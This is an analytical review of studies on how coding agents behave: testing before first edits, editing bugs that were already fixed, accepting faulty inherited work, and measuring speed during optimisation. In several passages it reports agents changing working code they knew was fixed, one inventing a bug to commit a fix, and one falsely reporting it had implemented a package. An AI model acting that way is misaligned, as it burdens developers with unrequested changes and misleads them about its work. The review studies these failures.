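Neither of the analysis's two main figures fully shows whether agents succeed more often when they test before their first edit. The gap between 91.4% and 86.3% concerns tests run before the first edit, but it pools all tasks, so easy tasks may account for some of it. The 56.3% figure compares runs on the same task, but it covers everything in the first 30% of a run, including tests run after an early edit. Comparing runs on the same task by whether they tested before their first edit would give better evidence than either figure.

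### Did looking before editing backfire?

The same analysis found that some sensible-looking habits were slightly more common in failed runs. Viewing a file before editing it had a 48.2% concordance with success, and searching the code before editing had 47.5%. The analysts list both as principles that "reverse" for AI agents and advise against forcing agents to follow them.

Both results are close to chance. The analysts counted a feature as predictive only if its concordance was above 55%. The equivalent cut-off in the other direction would be 45%, and neither habit falls that low. The analysts also describe a third habit, editing in response to an error message, as "essentially neutral" at 47.7%, only 0.2 points from the figure for searching. With enough pairs, a two-point gap from chance could be more than noise, but they give no pair counts for these habits. Even if the gap is real,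 it is too small to justify telling an agent not to look at a file.

Their explanation is that failing agents spend longer repeating the same cycle of viewing, searching, editing and testing, so they have more chances to show a good habit by accident. Failed runs on SWE-rebench tasks averaged 72.0 steps, compared with 56.2 for successful ones. But the difference nearly disappears when comparing pairs of runs on the same task, where the failed run used more shell commands in only 53% of pairs. A difference that size might still be enough to push a habit two or three points below 50%, which is the full gap to be explained.

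Run length also complicates a result that seems to support Mehtiyev and Assunção. Making the first edit within the first 15% of a run had a concordance with success of 42.8%, so attempts with an early edit failed more often than other attempts at the same task. But 15% is nearly 11 steps in a 72-step run and just over 8 in a 56-step run. A first edit at step 10 therefore counts as early only in the longer run, even though both agents took the same number of steps before it. Measuring the first edit by its step number would avoid this problem.

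In a first sample of 2,000 runs, the analysts' strongest same-task signal was running a test before installing any software the project depends on. Its concordance was 65.4%, and they were ready to report it under the headline "Reproduce before you fix". In the full data, its concordance fell to 53.7%, below their threshold. When all tasks were pooled, agents that installed first succeeded more often, at 58.4% against 51.6%.

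This is a good reason to distrust small samples, but it is weak evidence about bug reproduction because the feature recorded only whether a test came before an installation, not whether the test triggered the reported bug or came before the fix.

### Reading without running anything

An agent that spends thirty steps only reading before its first edit still has no baseline. Mehtiyev and Assunção's strongest results are about delaying edits, while the CoderForge figure is about running tests, so the two findings are compatible. A run that reads a little, runs a test and then edits would score well on both.

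In the CoderForge data, two agents tried to fix the same bug in a Python package called sepal_ui, and only one succeeded. Both began by planning and looking around the project. The successful agent then found the test folder, checked that the test tool worked, and had run the failing test by its seventh step. The other read a test file without running it, then searched the code three times in a row. Tests made up two-thirds of the successful agent's early commands and none of the other's.

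Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) measured the second pattern on newer models in *What Resolve Rate Hides*. They collected 2,500 runs from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 in three harnesses, and defined a search loop as ten or more searches or file reads in a row with no edit, test or other check between them. Search loops appeared in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. The association also held on SWE-bench Pro.

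Task difficulty also explains part of the link between search loops and failure. Search loops appeared in 34% of runs on the easiest tasks and 68% of runs on the hardest. Shu and colleagues found that several of their warning signs were more weakly associated with failure when they compared runs on the same task. They treat the loops as a reason to inspect a run, not as the cause of its failure.

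More reading wouldn't fix most of the failures of capable models. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' edits with the developers' own fixes. For GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and two Qwen3-Coder models, 60–69% of failures in two harnesses came from agents that had edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch. These agents lacked a correct change, or a way to tell that theirs was wrong.

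In five runs, the agent wrote a patch identical to the developers' and then undid it with further edits. All five earlier versions passed the benchmark's tests when Kim and colleagues submitted them. A test that failed on the original code and passed on the patched version would have given the agent a reason to stop editing.

Some reading is still necessary, because an agent often needs to know roughly where a bug is before it can reproduce it. Ceka and colleagues had Agentless, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write 30 reproduction tests for each of 20 bugs, first from the bug report alone and then with information about which code was probably at fault. The extra information raised the number of successful reproductions for ten of the bugs and lowered it for one. For a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, successes rose from 5 to 29 out of 30. Some other bugs were never reproduced, with or without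 the extra information.

### Testing after the edit

The correlation between validation and success could arise because early success leads to more validation. An agent that finds the right patch early has little left to do except check it.

Successful runs contain a lot of late checking. *Termination Lag* (2026) tracked when agents first produced a patch that would pass the benchmark. Among runs that produced one, the first edit was already correct in 38–82% of cases, depending on the agent and benchmark. After reaching a passing patch, the agents spent 48–63% of their remaining steps on verification and 15–29% on exploration. This late verification raises the validation share of a successful run, but it didn't help produce the patch.

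Failed runs often include tests too. In *SWE-Next* (2026), a project that turns real code changes into tasks for agents, agents ran at least one test command in 86.0% of failed runs and a reproduction script in 67.2%. Without the same figures for successful runs, we can't tell whether testing helps.

The evidence on final checks is mixed. Shu and colleagues looked for a recognised test or other check among the last five actions of a run, after the final source edit. It was missing from 63.2% of successful runs and 58.2% of failed ones. On SWE-bench Pro, however, it was missing more often from failed runs.

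*CUA-SWE* reports much larger differences. On mobile apps, agents that rechecked the relevant behaviour after their last edit succeeded 83.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% for agents that did not. The figures were 45.8% and 5.7% on web tasks, but the gap was smaller on games, at 16.6% and 12.8%. The benchmark's definition of success partly explains these gaps. It includes a check on how the agent validated its work, so an agent that skips validation can lose points even if its patch is correct.

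*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) graded how agents reached a passing patch. It examined 1,136 successful OpenHands runs from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and labelled 10.7% of them "Lucky Passes", meaning runs that succeeded despite skipping verification, retrying blindly, breaking things along the way, or working in a confused order. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model.

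A lucky pass can still be a correct patch, and the label depends on which order of steps the graders treat as good. Sahoo and colleagues compare each run with other successful runs on the same task and reward progress from exploration to implementation to verification. They count test commands as verification whenever they occur, so an agent that runs the failing test before editing may lose points for moving from verification back to implementation. A grading scheme built around baselines would reward testing both before and after the edit.

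### What newer models do

The most recent large collection, in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), contains 143,209 runs from 117 models. These include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than any model in the studies above but older than the strongest models of December 2026.

In the same harness, on the same 110 tasks, Opus 5 averaged 47.6 actions per run and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. On one task that both models solved in all five attempts, Opus 5 averaged 6.6 tests in 67.2 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.6 tests in 11.6 actions. Testing made up a much larger share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, so a ranking of agents by validation share, like the one behind the +0.50 correlation, would put it well ahead on this task even though Opus 5 ran more tests.

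Agents can reach similar success rates by working in different ways. Badertdinov and Golubev also compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. In every pair, the agents differed clearly on at least two of six measures of how they worked, such as the share of actions spent exploring and the number of tests. As a control, the researchers split a single agent's runs into two halves, and the halves differed this broadly only 6.4% of the time.

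Agents' habits also persist from project to project, as Mehtiyev and Assunção's flat lines would suggest. Badertdinov and Golubev described the behaviour of 111 agents on half of the projects using eight features, then tried to identify each agent from its behaviour on the other half. They identified the correct agent 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing. This may have been easier because the agents did not all attempt the same tasks.

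None of the six measures separates tests run before the first edit from tests run after it. They also count only tests run through recognised frameworks, so a short reproduction script that the agent runs directly with Python isn't counted. The collection shows how much Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol test, but not how often they run a baseline before editing.

Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness at several levels of reasoning effort and found that more effort mostly made it read more. From the lowest level to the highest, exploring and reading actions rose from 14.4 to 27.1 per run, while tests rose from 4.7 to 5.4, a difference small enough to be chance. The agent also became much more likely to review its own changes after the final edit, doing so in 12.7% of runs at the lowest level and 66.8% at the highest. Such a review lists the changed lines without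 running the original or the edited program.

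## What do coding agents do when the reported bug has already been fixed?

Every SWE-bench task contains an unfixed bug, so an agent that edits before testing can still be right. If the bug has already been fixed, the agent has to notice that no change is needed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents changed working code in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

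### The FixedBench experiment

The FixedBench benchmark consists of 200 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the researchers apply the developers' own fix, save it as the latest commit, and then give the agent the original bug report. In an ordinary run, the agent would get the code as it stood before the fix. The agent can discover that the bug is gone by running the report's example in the environment, which is already set up, or by reading the last commit.

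The right response is to abstain, which here means finishing without changing the working code. The agent may still add tests, comments or documentation, because the scoring script strips those out before it checks whether the patch is empty. Any other change counts as a failure, even a single harmless line.

The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 mini in OpenAI's Codex, Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI, and Qwen3.5-122B in Qwen Code. They also ran GPT-5.3 Codex in Sorcar, an open-source harness. None of the models abstained on more than 67% of the tasks, though all of them are older than the strongest models of December 2026.

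It is unclear how often agents encounter reports of already-fixed bugs in practice. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which up to 49% of bug reports were duplicates, but a duplicate report can describe a bug that hasn't been fixed yet.

An agent that never edited anything would get a perfect score on FixedBench, so the abstention rate means little without a second test on tasks that do need a change. For that test, the FixedBench study ran the same prompts on the original, unrepaired code. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which covers a wider range of situations, pairs tasks and scores agents on both acting and abstaining. It also defines abstention more broadly, to include refusing a request or asking for clarification.

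### Four prompts

The simplest prompt was the bug report with nothing added. The other three added an instruction before or after it.

| Prompt | Instruction added to the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 abstained | GPT-5.4 mini abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | Edit the codebase to address the task | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | Reproduce the bug, then fix it and check the fix | 65.5% | 47.5% |
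| Abstain or fix | Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, say so and change nothing; otherwise fix it and check the fix | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The margins of error are four to seven points. GPT-5.3 Codex in Sorcar followed the same pattern, abstaining on 57.6% of tasks with the bare report and 83.5% with the last prompt.

A careful team might write an ordering constraint like the reproduce prompt into its instructions. The prompt made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 13 points. These results may reflect the prompt's wording rather than the value of reproducing bugs. After asking for a reproduction, the prompt continues: "Then fix the issue and verify the reproduction now fails." It doesn't cover the case where the bug can't be reproduced, so an agent that follows it literally still has to fix something.

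Some of the unneeded edits therefore happened because agents followed an instruction that made no sense for the task. The experiment compares "reproduce, then fix it regardless" with "reproduce, then stop if it's gone". Gloaguen and colleagues did not test a prompt that asked agents to reproduce the bug and let them decide what to do next, so the effect of reproduction alone remains unknown.

Giving agents permission to stop did not visibly reduce how often they fixed bugs that were still present. Across the four prompts, Sonnet 4.6 solved 70.0% to 72.5% of these tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 60.8% to 69.0%. The margins of error were six or seven points, so the experiment could have missed a small drop.

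### Realising that the bug is gone

To find out what the agents had noticed, the researchers read 50 of Sonnet 4.6's runs and defined ten behaviours, such as checking the version history or reproducing the bug before editing. GPT-5.4 then labelled the Sonnet 4.6 runs, using the tool calls and their outputs but not Sonnet's private reasoning.

| Prompt | Tried to reproduce before editing | Realised the bug was gone | Abstained |
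|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 42.5% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Reproduce | 70.0% | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Abstain or fix | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.5% |

With the reproduce prompt, Sonnet 4.6 checked for the bug far more often than with the bare report, and more often realised that it was gone. But it edited the code just as often. It realised that the bug was gone in 159 of the 200 runs and abstained in only 131, so in at least 28 runs it edited code it had recognised as fixed. With the abstain-or-fix prompt, it realised that the bug was gone in 162 runs and abstained in 161.

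In at least one in seven runs with the reproduce prompt, the agent therefore ignored the result. Measuring before an edit helps only if the agent uses the result to decide what to do next. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the agent's idea of success matters more than its ability to reproduce a bug, and they suspect that this idea comes from training on tasks that always need a patch.

GPT-5.4's labels are rough. On 50 runs that the researchers also labelled, 80.5% of its labels were right, and they included 75.0% of the labels the researchers had assigned. At that accuracy, a gap of 1.5 points between two prompts is too small to be meaningful. The 15-point gap in abstention is more reliable because a script measured it without using GPT-5.4's labels. Labelling errors could explain the whole result only if GPT-5.4 had overstated what Sonnet 4.6 realised with one prompt but not with the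 other. The analysis also covers only Sonnet 4.6, so it can't explain why the reproduce prompt made GPT-5.4 mini worse.

Among the runs that received only the bug report, those in which the agent tried to reproduce the bug before editing were more likely to abstain. The agent made such an attempt in 49.2% of the runs that abstained and 30.0% of those that edited, which implies that about 75% of runs with an early attempt abstained, compared with 57% of the others. Checking the version history was more strongly associated with abstention. About 79% of the runs in which the agent checked it abstained, compared with 49% of the rest. These comparisons pool different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the gaps.

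In 87.1% of the runs where the agent edited code, it fixed something similar to the reported bug but not the bug itself. In 47.1%, it made an edit that didn't change the program's behavior, although GPT-5.4 applied that label more freely than the human readers did. FixedBench counts every code change as a failure regardless of quality, so some of the similar fixes may have been improvements, but nobody had requested them and a developer would have to review them.

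ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, where the benchmark originated, describes a clear case on its blog. GLM-5 was working on a bug report from a library for building agents when it found that an earlier commit had already fixed the problem. It then invented a bug in an unrelated part of the code and committed a fix without checking whether the fix changed anything.

### More thinking, a ready-made test and no history

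Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning level barely helped. With the bare report, abstention rose from 61.5% at the lowest of four levels to 65.8% at the highest. The main experiment also used the highest level but measured 60.5%, so two measurements of the same setting differed by 5.3 percentage points, more than the 4.3-point rise between the lowest and highest levels.

Including a correct test for the reported bug in the project helped more, raising Sonnet 4.6's abstention rate by 7.7 points to 72.7% of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini's by 9.5 points to 70.0%. The agents could have run that test and seen it pass, but they still changed working code in more than a quarter of the runs.

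In a harder version, the researchers deleted the version history and left the agent to install the software that the project needs. With the bare report, abstention fell to 50.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini, and the agents tried to reproduce the bug much less often than in the easier version. The researchers made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered more. With the abstain-or-fix prompt, the agents still abstained on 72.9% and 85.0% of tasks, respectively, so they could usually check without the history.

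### Other projects and newer models

FixedBench contains only Python code from popular projects. The SRI Lab post reports a separate experiment on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 135 from newer and less well-known projects. It included larger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The Claude models and GLM-5 abstained on about half the tasks, and most of the others on fewer than 30%. Coding scores predicted abstention rates poorly, but scores on BullshitBench, which tests whether models push back against nonsensical requests, predicted them better.

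GPT-5.4 mini abstained on only 24% of those tasks when given only the bug report, compared with 60.5% on FixedBench. The gap is a reason not to treat any single rate as a property of the model. Abstention rose to 30% when the model was told to reproduce the bug first, although the same instruction had lowered it on FixedBench. It rose to 77% when the model was explicitly given the option to abstain, which had also raised it on FixedBench.

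On one task, GPT-5.4 mini edited Django's PostgreSQL client straight away, ran the relevant test only afterwards, and submitted the unnecessary change. When given the option to abstain, it first tried to reproduce the same bug and then left the code alone.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on somewhat newer models in twelve situations where ordinary repair work goes wrong. In one, the agent receives a report of a bug that the code doesn't have. The researchers wanted the agent to submit an empty patch and a final report saying that the bug was absent.

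Only 10.7% of 812 runs by eight models delivered both. Lack of evidence was rarely why runs failed. Depending on the model, the agent had successfully run code related to the report before its first edit in 66% to 96% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the eight at fixing real bugs, did this in 65.7% of its runs but never delivered both. Qwen3-Coder 30B, the worst at fixing real bugs, delivered both most often, in 30.4% of its runs.

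These rates are not comparable with FixedBench's because the standard here is much stricter. A run fails if the agent leaves the code alone without naming the mismatch, or if the run never finishes. Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the run-length limit in 54.9% of these runs. Because runs can fail in these ways, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of zero doesn't mean that it edited working code every time. As in FixedBench, agents had evidence that they didn't act on.

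Chen and colleagues also have some evidence on whether agents break code that was already fixed, which FixedBench doesn't score. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-Coder 30B worked on 102 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose code already contained the repair. It attempted each task once with each of two versions of the harness, which behaved identically on these tasks. The benchmark's tests failed after 38 of the 203 runs with a known score, or nearly one in five. Qwen3-Coder 30B is a small model, and stronger ones may break less code.

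An unneeded edit can also change a program without failing any test. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* examined patches by 18 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, on tasks that did need a change. On average, about 11% of the separate pieces of code in a patch were not needed to pass the tests, and 89% of those unneeded pieces changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error on similar inputs. By the same measure, human developers' patches contained slightly more unneeded code, about 14%, although a stricter check found more in the models' patches. When a change is needed, recent agents therefore add about as much unneeded code as people do. FixedBench tests the earlier decision of whether to make a change at all.

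### When the fix is only partial

The abstain-or-fix prompt has a drawback. Gloaguen and colleagues took 150 tasks on which GPT-5 nano, a weak model, had written a patch that failed the benchmark's tests. They left that patch in the code and gave other agents the original report, so this time the right response was to edit.

| Model and prompt | Left the code alone, correct fix in place | Left the code alone, faulty fix in place |
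|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix | 88.5% | 93.6% |

An agent that could tell a correct fix from a faulty one would have a high figure in the first column of results and a low figure in the second. In every row, the second figure is at least as high as the first. The comparison is loose because the 150 tasks are harder than the full 200, but nothing in it suggests that the agents could tell the difference. The prompt made them more likely to stop in both situations without improving their judgment of when to stop.

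Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the faulty code alone in 106 of 150 runs. This also complicates the idea of an action bias, because an agent that simply preferred acting to not acting would have edited that code.

Reproducing the bug may contribute to the problem. If the faulty fix handles the example in the report, the agent tries that example, sees no error, and follows its instruction to change nothing.

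Sonnet 4.6 fixed 13 of the 150 tasks (8.7%) with the bare report and 9 (6.0%) with the abstain-or-fix prompt, while its wrong abstentions rose by 16, so most of the edits that the prompt prevented would have failed anyway. The faulty patch did more harm than either prompt. Without it, Sonnet 4.6 fixed 27.3% of the same tasks.

Whether a team should use the prompt depends on the bug reports it receives. For Sonnet 4.6, the prompt prevents 15.5 unneeded edits per 100 fully fixed reports and causes 10.6 wrong abstentions per 100 partly fixed ones. If the team considers these two errors equally bad, the prompt helps unless partly fixed reports outnumber fully fixed ones by more than about three to two.

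Newer models have the same difficulty with faulty work that looks finished. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task complete although hidden tests still failed, and gave five other agents the original request and the unfinished work without saying that anything was wrong. Of these cases, 165 came from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks in five languages, whereas FixedBench covers only Python.

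| Model | Solved from the original code | Solved from the unfinished work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

In the median DeepSWE case, the work the agents inherited already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Every agent looked at the inherited changes, and none discarded them to start again. Depending on the model, 59% to 88% of failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. The same agents passed most of those tests when they began from the original code. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, in which the agent treats the earlier work as a description of what is left to do and stops comparing that work with the request.

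In 11 of the 30 failed GPT-6-Sol runs that the researchers sampled, the model identified the defect in the earlier work and tried to repair it. Gemini-3.8-Flash, Qwen-3.8-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash each did so in at most 2 of 30.

In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash took over an unfinished encryption package that failed 11 hidden tests. The agent could pass all 11 when it started from the original code. This time, it inspected the inherited changes and ran the package's own tests, which all passed because they didn't cover what was missing. After 43 steps, it submitted the work without changing a file and reported that it had implemented the package.

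## Do agents measure speed before they try to make a program faster?

Agents asked to speed up a program usually measure its speed at some point. It is much less clear whether they do so before their first edit, because the largest studies recorded which commands agents ran but not whether they ran them before or after editing.

### Why optimisation is a clean test

An agent can fix a bug without a baseline and still pass the hidden tests. It can also make a program faster without a baseline, but then it can't know that it has, because a speedup is a ratio to the old runtime. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, use the usual definition:

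speedup = baseline runtime ÷ new runtime.

When the shop's order-history page loads in 0.8 seconds after an edit, the speedup is 5 if the page took 4 seconds before the edit, and 1, meaning no improvement, if it already took 0.8 seconds.

The total runtime doesn't tell the agent where to edit. For that it needs to know how the time divides between the parts of the program. Suppose one part takes a share *p* of the runtime and an edit makes that part *s* times faster. By a rule called Amdahl's law, the speedup of the whole program is

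1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

If the database accounts for 0.05 seconds of the page's 4 seconds, *p* is 1.25%, and even an instant query would speed up the page by a factor of only 1.013. If the database accounts for 3.9 seconds, an instant query would speed up the page by a factor of 40. The query may look the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell which case it faces by reading the code.

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) slowed down seven open-source applications, each built from several small services, and asked agents to restore the speed. In one application, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro merged seven calls between services into one. It also examined a lock that allowed only one request at a time to perform five cache reads, but left it alone because it considered the reads quick. They may be quick for a single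 request, but under heavy traffic every request had to queue for the lock, which was the main reason the application had become 141 times slower. After the agent's changes, requests still took about 6 seconds.

An agent can optimise code that never runs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, describe a run in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote a matrix multiplication routine, then compared the compiled programs and found them identical because the application was calling a different routine. *PerfAgent* (2026) lists three common failures of general-purpose agents: missing the real bottleneck, stopping at the first patch that passes, and testing complex changes too little.

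### Runs with and without timing

Accelerate Bench consists of 32 scientific programs that agents have eight hours to speed up. Liu and colleagues had five agents attempt every task three times, for a total of 480 runs, and searched the shell commands in each run for signs of timing or profiling.

| Commands found | Runs | Correct and at least 1.25 times faster | Average runtime saved |
|---|---|---|---|
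| No timing or profiling | 61 | 11.5% | 8.1% |
| Timing only | 251 | 37.1% | 22.2% |
| Profiling | 168 | 44.6% | 26.0% |

The last column shows the benchmark's reward, the share of the baseline runtime that the agent saved. Programs that were incorrect or no faster count as zero.

Runs that only timed the program saved 14.1 points more than runs that neither timed nor profiled it. But some programs are easier to speed up than others, and some models both measure more and optimise better. When Liu and colleagues adjusted for task and model, the difference fell to 4.4 points (95% interval −4.0 to 12.8). The difference for runs that profiled fell from 17.9 points to 8.1 (−2.9 to 19.0). Both intervals include zero, but they are also consistent with a large benefit. With only 61 runs in the timing-only group, there is too little data to settle the question.

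The groups also don't show whether an agent timed anything before it made changes. A run counts as timed if a timing command appears anywhere in it, even after the last edit, and even if the command failed or timed something irrelevant.

The benchmark also gives agents a public test that rebuilds the program, runs it and reports the runtime. In most tasks, the test also reports the baseline runtime or the speedup. In those tasks, an agent can edit first, call the test and still get a valid speedup. The search for timing commands could have missed these calls, so some of the 61 runs may have had good speed measurements. Skipping the baseline should also do less harm here than in a project where nobody has timed the old version.

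More testing didn't guarantee a better result. Testing made up a larger share of every agent's actions late in a run than early on. In the final third, the model Hy3 had the highest share, at 21.7%, but it reached a speedup of 1.25 in only 16 of 96 runs, the fewest of the five.

Agents also need to keep measuring after the first baseline, because later edits can undo earlier gains. Liu and colleagues were able to trace 31 runs that each produced several correct versions. Of 70 revisions, 36 were faster than the version before, but only 26 beat the best so far. In 11 of the 31 runs, the last version was more than 5% slower than the best one. Most versions were timed only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

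Other agents are better optimisers than these five, which also included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Grok 4.6. On a revised version of the benchmark, agents with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 at least doubled the speed of 22 or more of the 32 programs. Liu and colleagues did not analyse how often those two agents measured speed.

### One timing or ten

*FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent attempted 60 tasks three times, for a total of 1,080 runs. In half the tasks, agents had to make a program faster in its original language. In the other half, they had to rewrite it in Rust or Go, which usually run faster.

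A run was a strict success if the new program followed the rules, passed every functional check and was clearly faster than the original on every workload. The researchers timed the original code against itself and set the threshold for "clearly faster" above the differences that appeared by chance.

In 774 runs, the new program behaved correctly. It was clearly faster than the code it replaced in 329 of those runs, no different beyond measurement noise in 237, and slower in 208. The agent could often have caught the slowdown by timing both versions fairly before submitting.

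Wang and colleagues then searched the terminal logs for measuring habits.

| Habit | Share of runs | Strict success with it | Strict success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more benchmark cycles | 42.4% | 42.6% | 21.5% |
| Comparing two versions directly | 17.7% | 37.7% | 28.9% |
| Checking how much timings varied | 11.5% | 36.3% | 29.7% |
| Profiling | 7.1% | 36.4% | 30.0% |
| Running a timing command | 58.1% | 32.1% | 28.3% |

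Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The last habit, which Wang and colleagues call "single-shot timing", seems to cover more than runs in which agents timed their program once. Runs outside this category produced 128 successes, the same number that the paper reports for runs with no timing at all. The last row therefore appears to compare any timing with none, and many of its timed runs probably also appear in the first row.

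The type of task may hide some of the benefit of timing. Of the 128 successes without timing, 112 were rewrites in Rust or Go, where changing the language often brought enough speed by itself. Of the 96 successes that improved the program in its original language, 80 came from runs that timed something and 16 from runs that didn't. We can't calculate a success rate from this without knowing how many of the failed runs also timed something.

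The 21-point gap for repeated measurement is harder to dismiss, although it is still a correlation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash may explain part of it, because it repeated its measurements most often, in 70.6% of runs, and had the highest success rate, at 40.0%. The other five agents together repeated measurements in about 37% of runs and succeeded in 29%. That difference alone would produce a gap of only about two points. Differences between tasks could explain more, because an agent has a reason to keep measuring a promising optimisation but may give up if it has found nothing.

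Few agents checked whether their timings were repeatable. In 139 runs, an agent timed its edits without checking how much the timings varied, and ended up with a speedup that was within the noise. At least 500 runs must have timed something without this check, since 58.1% of runs timed something and only 11.5% checked the variation.

A baseline can also measure the wrong thing. GPT-6 Astra was speeding up a program that processes YAML, a format for configuration files. It built a test with 10,000 entries and cut the time from about 1.54 seconds to between 15 and 20 milliseconds, an apparent speedup of up to 100 times. On the benchmark's own workloads, the speedup was 1.146 times, just below the noise threshold of 1.157. The agent had timed the old version properly, but its artificial test didn't include reading real files.

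Thorough measurement didn't always help. On an XML parser, Claude Sonnet 5 profiled the program, compared versions and ran repeated benchmarks, then submitted code that was 10% slower than the original.

### Adding and removing measurements

In the two studies above, the agents chose how much to measure. Three other experiments varied the measurements available to agents, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

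Zhang and colleagues scored agents from 0, for no improvement on a slowed-down application, to 100, for a full return to its original speed. In the main experiment, agents had a script that simulated user traffic, but their instructions didn't tell them to measure anything. Of the 982 runs that scored zero, 48.7% had made valid changes that didn't reduce the delay. The researchers also gave one agent a new profiling tool that ran traffic tests, profiled the services and traced requests between them.

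Claude Code with Qwen3.7-Max averaged 39.4 over three runs of the 65 tasks without the tool, and scored 47.7 with it. The share of tasks with any improvement rose from 45.6% to 58.5%. Scores rose on four of the seven applications, stayed the same on one and fell on two, PetClinic and Pitstop.

The agent scored 0, 0 and 75.3 on a hotel-booking application without the tool. In the two failed runs, it read the code and blamed excessive calls between services. With the tool, it timed two versions under load at 22.2 seconds and 10.8 milliseconds, and found that a shared database was the main problem. This measurement led it to fix the database as well as the excessive calls, and it scored 88.8.

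The agent completed the 65 tasks only once with the tool. Its three earlier averages were all between 37.9 and 40.2, so the gain is less likely to be luck. But another agent in the same study scored from 34.8 to 46.6 with no change to its setup, so the result needs repeating.

Wang and colleagues tested feedback on 25 tasks with GPT-6 Astra. The agent solved 4 tasks in its first round, then had two more rounds to improve its work.

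| Information between rounds | Tasks solved after three rounds |
|---|---|
| None, only another attempt | 8 |
| The measured speedup | 10 |
| Timings with information about noise | 7 |

Just trying again took the agent from 4 tasks to 8. Telling it the speedup added at most two more, and more detailed feedback did slightly worse than none. With 25 tasks, differences this small could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues, however, point to the whole rise from 4 to 10 when they say that timing feedback "directly resolves" the agents' weakness in measuring.

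The third experiment, in *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), removed a scoring tool. Agents can normally submit draft versions of small numerical programs to this tool, which returns the speedup over a baseline. Without it, agents' speedups were on average 0.88 times as large, and the runs cost 1.69 times less. The agents without the tool were also limited to one final answer. However, among agents with that limit, those with the tool still did better than those without it, so the feedback itself seems to matter.

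Budanaz and colleagues also tried adding a performance toolkit, which cut costs by a factor of 1.21 but made no measurable difference to speed. Identical runs varied so much that the experiment could detect only speed differences of about 1.3 times or more, so this doesn't contradict the profiling result. The experiment also covered only three open-weight models.

All three experiments changed the information agents could get while they worked. None compared agents required to time the original program before editing with agents free to edit first.

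### Baselines that don't hold still

A benchmark's own baseline can be unreliable too. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, checked three benchmarks built from real projects. Each task comes with the original code and a reference patch that is supposed to make it faster. The researchers ran both versions three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine.

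| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Reference patch faster in all 12 trials | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Benchmark's own rule met in all 12 trials | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in runtime | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Typical variation between trials, in percentage points | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

Requiring success in all 12 trials is strict. If the trials were independent, a patch with a 95% chance of passing each one would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. The rules also differ. GSO generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 on every selected test, so a patch can be faster every time and still fail.

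SWE-Perf's timings varied less than those of the other two benchmarks, but its typical reference patch hardly changed the runtime. The −0.03% comes from a cautious score that counts only statistically supported gains, so the raw change may be larger. Still, an agent that copied one of these patches could appear to succeed on one machine and fail on another.

The choice of benchmark also affects which agent looks best. Eight agents appeared on the public rankings of both GSO and SWE-fficiency, and the two rankings ordered 9 of the 28 pairs of agents differently. The agent with GPT-5 came seventh on one and second on the other. Chen, Sun and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the scoring rules, because SWE-fficiency gives very heavy weight to an agent's few worst results.

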